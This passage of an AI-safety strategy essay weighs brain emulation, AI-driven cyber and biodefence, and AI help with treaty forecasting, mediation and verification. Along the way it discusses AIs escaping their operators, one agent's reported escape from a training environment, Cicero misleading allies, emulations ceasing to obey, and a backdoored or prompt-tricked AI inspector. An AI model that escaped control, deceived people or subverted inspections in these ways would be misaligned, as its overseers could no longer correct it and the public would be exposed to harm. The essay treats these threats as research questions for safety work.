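Working models are also far from matching a human brain. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems put a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, into a simulated body that could walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model can't form memories. An emulated researcher who couldn't form memories would be useless for a century of work. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had to estimate the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

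The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust expected proofreading alone to cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a whole mouse brain. Schons now sees a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

In his optimistic estimate, a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, though he thinks it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first one to be generic, because scientists will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would have no expertise in alignment, and its operators would have no particular reason to trust it.

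Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes an attempt to give more biologists access to fast imaging, at a cost that is tiny by AI companies' standards. Stanford has a more ambitious plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain, which it would train on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if the project succeeds, a model trained to match a brain's activity could be a simulation rather than an emulation.

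### How much an AGI could speed things up

An AGI could design the experiments and do all the proofreading, but it would still have to wait for neurons to mature and for tests and scans to finish. The sceptical memo allows three to twelve months to learn how neurons change, since each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature. Tests on mice and the human scan each take another two to four months. These stages mostly have to happen one after another. The memo estimates a total of at least six months if almost everything works the first time, and considers more than a year more realistic.

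In Yudkowsky's best case, the first developers have between three months and two years. A project with close to three months would run out of time before it had a single emulation. One with two years might have some time left to use emulations, but probably couldn't run them at anywhere near 10,000 times normal speed.

The memo puts the limit for a detailed brain simulation at about five times normal speed. Such a simulation updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and thousands of chips have to exchange results before the next update. At five times normal speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds. At 10,000 times, each step would last 10 nanoseconds, which is too short for a signal to cross a data centre because light travels only about three metres in that time.

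Fifty researchers working at five times normal speed would produce 250 researcher-years of work each calendar year and finish in 20 years what would otherwise take them a century. The memo's central estimate is that each emulation would need the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour, so fifty would cost about $17.5 billion a year. A thousand of Bensinger's monitors would need the equivalent of 20 million chips, which is half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 according to the forecast the memo uses.

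These figures are based on present chips, and a simpler model of the brain might run much faster without leaving out anything important. Arbital's genie could also use molecular machines to build better computers. But an AI able to invent such machines is no longer passively safe, and the same problem arises with destroying the world's GPUs. A standard reply to the emulation plan is that a civilisation able to run people on computers could probably build AI that outperforms them, and that somebody would.

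### Dangers of the research and of the copies

Understanding how brains work might help people build AI. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that scientists trying to emulate a brain would learn how it learns, and that somebody would then use those methods to build a brain-like AGI before the emulation was ready. It presents mapping every neuron before anyone understands how they learn as more promising. Such a map would help, but modelling the cells also requires some knowledge of how they learn.

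This objection is weaker against a project that already has an AGI and keeps its results secret. The sceptical memo estimates that investing $100 million before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

The emulated group would also be very powerful. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person could think fast and modify their own mind while being cut off from the rest of humanity. It nevertheless treats such a person as a more or less aligned AGI and attributes the expected harm to the research. That seems too optimistic about the emulations. If the operators visited the fifty researchers once a week, the researchers would experience about 190 years between visits. In that time they could change their minds about almost anything, including whether to keep following orders.

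They might also be bad copies. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even small genetic differences affect how people think and feel, so a small error in the rules for changing synapses could alter a copy's personality. According to the sceptical memo, a copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". A fast copy could live through a century in four days, and its operators would find it hard to tell whether its new opinions came from wisdom or damage. A hostile AI could exploit this by building a device that slightly changed everyone it copied, so that the operators would hand the alignment problem to people whose values the AI had chosen.

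Finally, the plan could seriously wrong the copies. The volunteers have to die, at least temporarily, and whoever controls the computers could pause, duplicate or delete the copies. If emulations can suffer, a year of Arbital's example would contain 500,000 years of life in isolation, and nobody could know beforehand whether the volunteers would still consent after the first thousand years.

### Enhancing researchers first

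Emulation is only one way to get better researchers. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that brain–computer interfaces, which connect a living brain directly to a machine, might arrive long before emulation and help with alignment. They would not require anyone to die, but faster communication with a computer may not give people better ideas. Genetic selection would mean choosing embryos more likely to be highly intelligent, but the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, however good the selection method became.

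Some people think AI development should wait until some humans have been enhanced. Carlsmith attributes this view to MIRI's leadership as of early 2024, citing a statement about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They believed that people at their present level of ability should not try to solve alignment at all, and that humanity should first enhance some people's minds, for instance by uploading them, and let those people solve it. Carlsmith points out that this would probably require a long worldwide pause in AI development.

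One supporter, asked how enhanced researchers would solve alignment, said they could use any method they liked once they stopped expecting success from methods that sometimes fail. On this view, the enhancement has to improve people's judgement about their own ideas, not just their intelligence. A critic replied that anyone who won't trust a complex machine they can't analyse should be just as worried about a person with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status. The supporters' best answer is that people start with human values, but an enhancement could change those too, as it does in Cederborg's story of the group that rushes to launch a sovereign.

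Others doubt that enhancement is necessary. One commenter had recommended it to MIRI as early as 2011. He or she thought MIRI had been overconfident then about solving alignment quickly, and that MIRI was probably overconfident now about how hard alignment is. Another suggested first trying a multi-year training programme for talented people. Carlsmith accepts that AI could help develop enhancement, but thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up now on using AI for alignment directly.

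The length of the pause is the most serious practical problem. If Schons's optimistic date is right and no AGI helps, the pause would have to last more than 20 years. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a given chip would do about a billion times as much useful work by then, so the pause would probably have to cover algorithms research too.

The sceptical memo concludes that emulation could matter to the arrival of AGI only under a worldwide moratorium. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 percent chance that the world would then agree to a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 percent. These are guesses, and people who think unenhanced researchers have almost no chance of solving alignment should put the first number much higher. A higher number would not make governments more likely to agree to the moratorium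 or maintain it for 20 years.

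## Defending the world against hostile AI

Defensive work would aim to help everyone else survive if careless developers built a dangerous AI, whereas a worldwide moratorium would stop them from building it. If nobody could break into important computers, and doctors could contain any new disease within weeks, a hostile AI would have far fewer ways to do lasting harm.

Carlsmith lists several defensive jobs for AI. It could secure software, watch for AIs that have escaped their operators, block attempts to manipulate people, and prepare for engineered diseases with cheap tests, faster vaccines and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Many of these make good bounded tasks. Repairing one program has a clear end and needs few resources, most people would welcome the result, and current AI can already do much of the work. But such repairs, however many, might not make the world able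 to withstand a hostile AI.

### Christiano's case for competitive AI

Christiano thinks alignment researchers should aim for "competitive" AI, which performs about as well as an unaligned system, rather than an AI that can do one particular pivotal act. In a discussion of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, he said he wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI. People could then expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He also wanted AI to help make policy, enforce the law and respond to dangerous new technologies.

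Bensinger replied that equal capability doesn't solve the problem when attackers have the advantage. He thought that even if developers could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, they would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. Otherwise, everyone's survival would depend on the unaligned systems happening not to find a way to kill them.

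Christiano objected that people could say the same about terrorists, who also "happen" not to have found a way to kill everybody. He expects destruction to get easier gradually, and people to respond much as they do now, by building protections against particular weapons and restricting them through laws and treaties. Where narrow agreements could not work, they would aim for stronger general ones, and perhaps eventually a world government.

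The two men also measured time differently. Christiano thinks it is more useful to measure time by how much thinking and acting gets done than by calendar years. If AI does most of the work, five calendar years could contain the equivalent of millennia of ordinary history, with plenty of chances to build new institutions.

Using AI for defence helps only if defence speeds up as much as attack. Suppose that, without AI, somebody would take 10 years to invent a weapon and everyone else would take 12 to build a protection against it, leaving the protection two years late. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the protection is about ten weeks late. If factories and courts limit the protection to a threefold speedup while the weapon still gets the tenfold one, the protection is three years late, which is worse than without AI.

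### The price of defence

Bensinger's reply concerned equal capability, but Christiano had described a large coalition facing a smaller one. Let *R* be the defenders' resources divided by the attackers', and let *k* be the amount that defenders must spend to cancel one unit of spending on attack. The defenders hold out if

R > k

If careful governments and companies control 99 percent of the world's AI, *R* is 99. They can then mount a defence that takes 50 times as many resources as the attack, but not one that takes 1,000 times as many. Christiano's hope therefore depends on *k* being fairly low for every kind of attack that could be fatal.

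*R* may also change quickly. One commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about whether a single AI could suddenly gain enormous power by improving itself or seizing computers. If it could, it might soon outgrow a large coalition of slightly weaker systems. Another commenter answered that the weaker systems would have taken most of the easy opportunities before such an AI arrived. Carlsmith mentions this effect too, but doubts that it is the best focus for safety work. Law-abiding AIs would also leave some opportunities open, such as stealing money and hijacking other people's computers.

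Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop a bad one. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Sometimes the only adequate defence is to prevent the bad AGI from existing. He doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

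Byrnes describes three possibilities that are more drastic. Somebody could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI, friendly AGIs could defend the world without accepting human correction, or people could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use an AGI so aggressively. His point about trust is a particular problem for bounded tasks, because an AI that asks permission before each step may respond too slowly, but letting it act without permission would make it close to a sovereign.

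Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, prefers the term "AI defence system" to "pivotal act". Her term leaves open what form the defence would take, and she thinks it is less likely to start unproductive political arguments. It also makes clear that researchers would have to align an AI capable enough to take part in the defence. Such an AI would not be passively safe, and neither would an AI that ran an army as well as the enemy's AI did. Christiano's plan therefore relies on safety by design just as much as Yudkowsky's pivotal acts do.

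### From a software flaw to a repaired computer

Repairing software is the best practical test of these arguments so far. The work has about five steps:

1. Somebody finds a flaw. AI has made this much faster and cheaper.
2. Somebody confirms that the flaw is real, serious and not already known. AI can help by reproducing it, but people still do much of the checking.
3. A programmer writes a patch, which is a small change that removes the flaw, and makes sure that it breaks nothing else. AI can often draft the patch.
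4. The program's maintainers release the new version. Attackers can then compare it with the old one to find out where the flaw was.
5. Users install the new version. A phone may do this overnight, but a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and some old devices can't accept updates at all.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how well AI systems could find and patch software flaws on their own. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The contest did not test whether volunteer maintainers would accept the patches or whether users such as hospitals would install them.

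### The record of Project Glasswing

Those later steps matter a great deal in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gives selected organisations early access to the company's Mythos models so that they can repair important software before attackers have anything as good. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month.

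Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. They had patched 75 of the flaws, taking two weeks per patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The backlog then grew. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Garrity's post, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that total findings had risen by nearly 12,000 in two months and fixes by 15.

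These figures make the project look somewhat worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patched flaws, including some whose maintainers never reported back to Anthropic. The dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone. Still, 629 is only about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. At the average pace of those seven months, maintainers would need about four more years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

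Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He used his tools to examine 34 of them and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding and prepares evidence before contacting anyone. Maintainers have fixed the flaws described in 80 percent of its 120 reports. This suggests careful checking gets more flaws fixed per report, but it also limits how many reports a project can send.

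Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw owns the code. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Companies using another of its tools patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The issues may differ in severity, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. The AI can do its part in both cases, and most of the delay comes from having to get somebody else's attention and agreement.

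### Repairing flaws before attackers find them

Suppose that an attacker will independently discover a given flaw after τ days on average, and is equally likely to do so on any day. If the repair takes *T* days, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw first is

1 − exp(−T/τ)

When τ is a year and the repair takes 90 days, the chance is about 22 percent. If better AI reduces τ to 60 days and the repair still takes 90, the chance rises to 78 percent. Defenders would have to finish the repair in about two weeks to bring the chance back to about 22 percent.

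Anthropic is giving maintainers less time to repair a flaw before making it public, because other AIs increasingly find the same flaws. It used to wait 90 days after reporting a flaw. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but it can't make a repair possible. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure, or in technical standards that many programs share, may take longer to repair, and will agree a separate timetable for those.

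Defenders' one real advantage is that they can go first. If a program's owners use the best available AI to find and repair every flaw it can detect, an attacker with the same AI will find nothing. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading models in computer security, so owners with early access have about that long to make repairs. That is ample time for a patch that takes two weeks, but too little to clear a backlog of several years.

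They can also shrink programs and reduce their "attack surface", which is everything in a program that an outsider can reach. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports on an effort to do this in 25 open-source projects. Removing an unnecessary feature also removes its undiscovered flaws, including any that only a stronger AI would find. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls this the one approach that reliably works.

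### What attackers have done so far

VulnCheck counted 93,450 entries added to the public catalogue of software flaws in 2026 by November 9. Of the 442 entries it traced to Anthropic, it found only two that attackers had exploited. But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, the number they exploit will double too.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises his reasons. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defender's AI often has no clear sign that it has succeeded. Chismon quotes a maxim of Flake's: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but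 a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so somebody has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

This supports Byrnes's point about trust, at least for ordinary companies. The NCSC suggests judging each defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These criteria would also be a sensible way to decide which tasks to give a limited AI. Britain is planning a national "Cyber Shield" in which, according to Computer Weekly, some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against them, without necessarily waiting for a person.

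In September, Martin wrote that the number of patches had reached a record but attacks had not yet risen similarly. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Their tools were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though later ones might not be.

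AI systems that broke into real organisations during security tests in the summer also mostly used basic methods, such as taking exposed passwords and keys. Companies could therefore make themselves much safer from today's AI without new inventions. But they have known about most of these precautions for decades and still neglect them. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

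### From a new disease to a protected population

Defending people against an engineered disease involves some of the same steps as repairing software, but vaccines can't be sent over the internet.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the disease | Spotting unusual genetic sequences in samples from hospitals and sewage | Collecting the samples |
| Test for it | Designing a test | Making and distributing the kits |
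| Find a vaccine or drug | Most of the design work | Laboratory experiments |
| Show that it is safe and works | Planning trials and analysing results | Waiting for people's bodies to respond |
| Produce it | Planning production | Building factories and obtaining materials |
| Protect people | Deciding where supplies should go | Transport, medical staff and people's consent |

Covid-19 showed how much these steps can differ in length. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it on December 18. Instant design by AI would have cut less than 1 percent of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation. At the end of 2021, only about a tenth of people in the poorest countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

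AI might help more with an unfamiliar virus. Moderna was able to work quickly because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target. AI might also find drugs that work against whole families of viruses, which companies could test and stockpile before an outbreak.

Delays are harmful because infections multiply. If 100 people have a disease when doctors discover it, and the number doubles every five days, about 400,000 will have it after 60 days. Discovering it 15 days earlier would reduce that number to an eighth. The example exaggerates the growth, since most people would start avoiding each other long before the numbers got that high, but early detection would still do more good than a slightly faster design.

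Defences that work against any germ avoid some of the delay. Good masks, clean indoor air and ultraviolet lamps don't depend on knowing what the disease is, so people can have them ready in advance. They serve much the same purpose as removing unnecessary features from a program. They don't have to stop every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections will make the outbreak shrink. If each would infect ten, the measures would have to prevent more than 90 percent.

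Defenders can also stop some attackers before they have a disease to release. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the checking software missed many of them. After its makers repaired it, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The repair went fairly smoothly because only a few organisations had to cooperate.

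The remaining 3 percent could still matter, because an attacker who tried 100 versions, each with an independent 3 percent chance of passing the check, would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. Most of the versions would probably not make effective weapons, and a hundred strange orders might attract attention. But better software can't help with a supplier that doesn't check its orders, or with an attacker who owns a DNA-making machine.

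The inequality's *k* is probably far higher for diseases than for software. A small laboratory might be able to make a virus that would cost the rest of the world trillions of dollars to fight. Having 99 percent of the world's AI would not make up for that disadvantage unless the defenders had already built most of the protection.

### Watching for rogue AI

Defenders could also look for the hostile AI itself. They would have to notice its activity, find the computers it was using and shut them down. AI can search huge numbers of records for suspicious behaviour, and a company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer within minutes. But a careful hostile AI might spread itself over many computers in several countries, and some of those computers might belong to people who wanted it to keep running.

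A defensive AI would have to obey laws that a hostile one could ignore. A security company can usually act only on its clients' systems. Police need evidence of a crime and have no authority abroad, and an army that attacked computers in another country might start a war. The owner of the suspect AI might deny that it was dangerous, or might want it to take over. Critch's "AI immune system" would need wide political agreement for the same reasons.

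Staying within the law also has advantages. Defenders can openly hire people, buy hardware and ask the authorities for help, and the public is more likely to believe them. These advantages matter more in a long contest than in a short one.

### When one successful attack is enough

Supporters of defence often compare its layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. If four independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, one attack in 10,000 succeeds.

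That may still not be enough if attacks take few resources to repeat. With 1,000 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent, the same as in the invented example of a world without any protection. The layers also have to block the route the attacker takes. Good computer security does not stop an AI that persuades a laboratory worker to release a virus, and a vaccine does not stop one that takes control of nuclear weapons. If success in a single area is enough for an AI to win completely, strong defences in all the others will not prevent it.

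Much depends on whether people can recover from a successful attack. Thieves who break into a bank do serious damage, but the bank can replace the money and repair the flaw. A disease that makes people ill quickly and spreads slowly gives doctors a chance to contain it. In cases like these, defenders can lose many times and still improve faster than the attackers, which is how Christiano expects society to cope.

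People can't take back a stolen AI model once copies have spread, or stop a virus that has infected most of the world before anybody falls ill. They would also have no second chance against an AI that had gained control of enough weapons, or had improved itself so fast that nobody could oppose it. The best protection against some of these dangers is to remove the opportunity, for example by keeping weapons disconnected from any network. The only reliable protection against an AI that could improve itself that fast may be to prevent anyone from building it.

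Defensive work can therefore raise the level of capability at which a hostile AI becomes fatal, and much of it is safe enough to start now. But AI progress can overtake that level. Each new generation of AI may find flaws that the previous one missed, so defenders have to check everything again with an AI at least as good as the attackers'. Although each repair is a bounded task, the work has to continue for as long as anyone is free to build a stronger AI.

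## Helping governments and companies agree on limits

If governments and companies agreed to limit how powerful AI may become, defenders would not have to keep up with a stronger generation every few months. An early AGI could help governments and companies agree by doing bounded jobs, such as forecasting a risk or checking a data centre's records. People would then decide what to do with the results and carry out the agreement themselves.

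### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes the change humanity needs from how it comes about. He would call it a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed the change on everyone, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each did part of the work.

Critch's example is the "AI immune system", a more secure internet with pulse emitters that can shut down rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, and each state might install them on its own territory. Critch expects this much coordination to be very difficult and does not predict that humanity will manage it. But the world would change a piece at a time, and nobody would have to fear that a single group was about to change all of it.

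Sharing the work among many institutions would still require the worldwide monitoring and force that Yudkowsky objected to. One reader thought that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small warhead, so a false alarm would launch a missile, perhaps at a building in China or Russia. Another worried that a rogue AI would hack the system to keep the alarm from sounding.

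A commenter who knew a lot about hardware attacks replied that people can already build devices that are practically impossible to hack. Such a device has code that nobody can change, never runs outside programs, accepts very few inputs and compares the results of several separate computers. But a program that recognises rogue AI would have to interpret huge amounts of unfamiliar data and need frequent updates, which give a hacker a way in. An agreement is therefore safer if it depends on something a simple device can measure, such as the number of operations a chip has performed.

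A pivotal process may still need force, but only against those who refuse to take part. AI could reduce their number by giving more governments and companies a reason to join.

### Why rivals may fail to agree

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Carlsmith imagines that your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent and the two share influence.

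A few more invented numbers turn this into a calculation. Say that your country values extinction at 0, a world shaped by the rival at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and a world it shapes itself at 1. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Your country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

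Your country should hold back if the rival holds back and rush if the rival rushes. If it isn't sure what the rival will do, it should hold back when it thinks the rival is more than about 46 percent likely to hold back.

Ignorance, distrust and conflicting interests can each prevent an agreement. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma, and will rush, if it puts the chance of extinction at only 5 percent when anybody rushes and 1 percent when nobody does. A government that accepts Carlsmith's figures but thinks its rival will probably cheat will also rush. So will one that trusts its rival completely but thinks a world shaped by that rival would be hardly better than extinction. If a shared world is worth the average of the two countries' worlds, this last government will rush when its rival's world is worth less than about 0.11.

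### Showing people the danger

An AI could search for ways current systems fail, reproduce a failure in a sealed laboratory, and prepare records that let other researchers repeat the test. This is a bounded task that ends when outsiders can reproduce the result. Unlike in Yudkowsky's example of GPT-4 arguing on Twitter, the audience could be the few hundred people who decide whether to sign an agreement.

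Some evidence suggests that AI can change minds with facts. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans talked with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

Real failures can change what companies do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company says the pause set it back against competitors. The escape was unplanned, but an AI that could safely demonstrate such failures would let people learn from them before they happened in the outside world.

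An AI that can persuade a minister of a real danger can also do so when the danger is imaginary. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested the political persuasiveness of AI on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government would have good reason to distrust arguments from a rival's AI, so experiments it can repeat on its own computers are much better evidence.

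Demonstrating that an AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. A general who watches an AI break into a well-defended network may conclude that his country needs one before anyone else gets it. In the model above, such a demonstration would make losing control look more likely, but it would also make winning the race look more valuable.

### Forecasting the results of each choice

Governments could ask an AI what would probably happen with and without an agreement. They could put the same questions to several systems from different countries and score each system on events that all sides can observe. A shared record of accurate forecasts might bring the governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

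AI has quickly become good at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems came first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

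Those contests use questions whose answers become known within months. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the score. Even a forecast of a smaller AI disaster takes a long time to test. If one system put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent a year and another put it at 5 percent, ten years without a disaster would favour the first system by only about 1.5 to 1.

The systems would also have to answer conditional questions. If they predict fewer disasters in a world with an agreement, this may be because governments sign agreements when they are already getting on well, and the agreement itself might make little difference. Human forecasts have the same problem, but people may overlook it when the forecaster has just won a contest.

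Forecasting is probably most useful for smaller questions that affect the terms of an agreement, such as how soon a country could make its own advanced chips. An AI can show that it is reliable on these questions, and a mistake would not be fatal if the agreement allowed revisions.

### Finding and negotiating terms

An agreement on AI might have to settle ten issues, including the size of permitted training runs, inspectors' access and the punishment for cheating. If each issue had four possible answers, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible agreements, too many for diplomats to compare. Each side could tell an AI mediator in confidence how much it cares about each issue, and the mediator could look for a combination that both sides prefer to no agreement.

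In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a simpler kind of mediation. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a disputed political question. A language model drafted several statements for each group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them and picked the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised that statement and the AI revised it. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members' opinions also moved closer together.

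That system used a language model from 2022, which is very weak by today's standards. Since then, people have tried AI with larger groups. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort the ideas and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas had very broad support.

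No one in either case could gain a military advantage by pretending to agree. The board game Diplomacy comes a little closer, because its seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of players in an online league. Later researchers found that its success came more from strategy than from communication, and that it sometimes misled its allies. Governments would need to be sure that a mediator would never mislead them.

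Governments and companies would also be tempted to lie to an AGI mediator. A country that exaggerated how much it disliked inspections might get something in return for accepting them. Each side would want to know who had trained the mediator, and China would be unlikely to tell an American model its real priorities.

Mediation is most useful when an acceptable agreement exists but nobody has found it. If one country insists on permanent superiority and another on at least equality, even the best mediator could not satisfy both. It could tell them so, and it might be able to reduce the conflict. For example, a promise to share medicines and other benefits of AI would make an agreement more valuable to the country that expected to lose the race.

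### Verifying compliance

AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a company needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Scher and colleagues think this makes verification practical. Governments could track new chips from the few factories that make them, and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. An AI could compare these records much faster than people can and flag, for example, a warehouse that uses far more electricity than its owner's business requires.

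Inspectors also have to know what people are using the chips for, because an agreement may allow running a finished model but not training a new one. Scher and colleagues want to put tamper-resistant devices on the chips to detect which is happening, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. A device that only counts operations or limits connections between chips could be simple enough to resist hacking.

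The most original task for AI here would be to inspect secrets without revealing them. Suppose the United States wants permission to train a new model and has to prove to an international body that this is safe. The proof may depend on America's best algorithms. Carlsmith points out that if any of the body's staff are secretly working for China, those algorithms will leak and may speed up hidden projects. Within one country, companies can usually trust a government regulator with such secrets, but rival powers have no regulator they both trust.

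An AI inspector might be able to check compliance without revealing secrets. Both governments would examine the inspector and a sealed computer together. The Americans would load their code and training records, the inspector would check them against the agreed rules, and the only output would be "complies" or "does not comply". The operators would then erase everything else, whereas a human inspector would remember what he or she had read. This works much like Alice's theorem prover, which reveals whether a proof exists but not the proof.

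Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted verification only as a possible solution, and it has several weak points. Whoever trained the AI inspector might have given it a hidden flaw that lets one side's violations through. The host might supply false records, or hide instructions in the code that trick the inspector into approving it. Separate meters on the chips could show whether the records match the work the chips did, but they would provide no information about chips that inspectors had never found.

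Honest mistakes could be dangerous too. If AI inspectors checked 2,000 data centres every month and wrongly reported a violation in one check out of 1,000, they would make about 24 false accusations a year. Governments would need a calm way to investigate each one before anyone imposed sanctions or attacked a building.

Hidden research is harder to find than hidden data centres, because a few researchers with a modest number of chips can look for better algorithms almost anywhere. Carlsmith thinks that ruling out such research with high confidence would require surveillance much more frightening than monitoring chips.

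### Whether these are pivotal weak acts

Forecasting and mediation can be safe enough to count as pivotal weak acts, since present systems already do versions of both. But neither stops a dangerous project by itself. At most, they make governments more likely to stop one.

An agreement on limits could be strategically sufficient, but the AI's task would be only one of its causes, in the same way that a good translator can be one cause of a peace treaty. Governments would still have to sign the agreement, pay for inspectors and punish violations for years, and any of them could change its mind.

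The inspector that reveals only a verdict comes closest to a pivotal weak act. It could be fairly weak and work inside a sealed computer, and it would do something no person can. If two governments accepted the danger and wanted an agreement, and only the fear of losing secrets stopped them, this one task might be enough to make the agreement possible. Yudkowsky could answer that such governments would probably find another solution, such as sharing the secrets or stopping all development without exceptions. Scher and colleagues chose the second option for the most capable AI, and think their plan would work with verification methods that mostly exist already.

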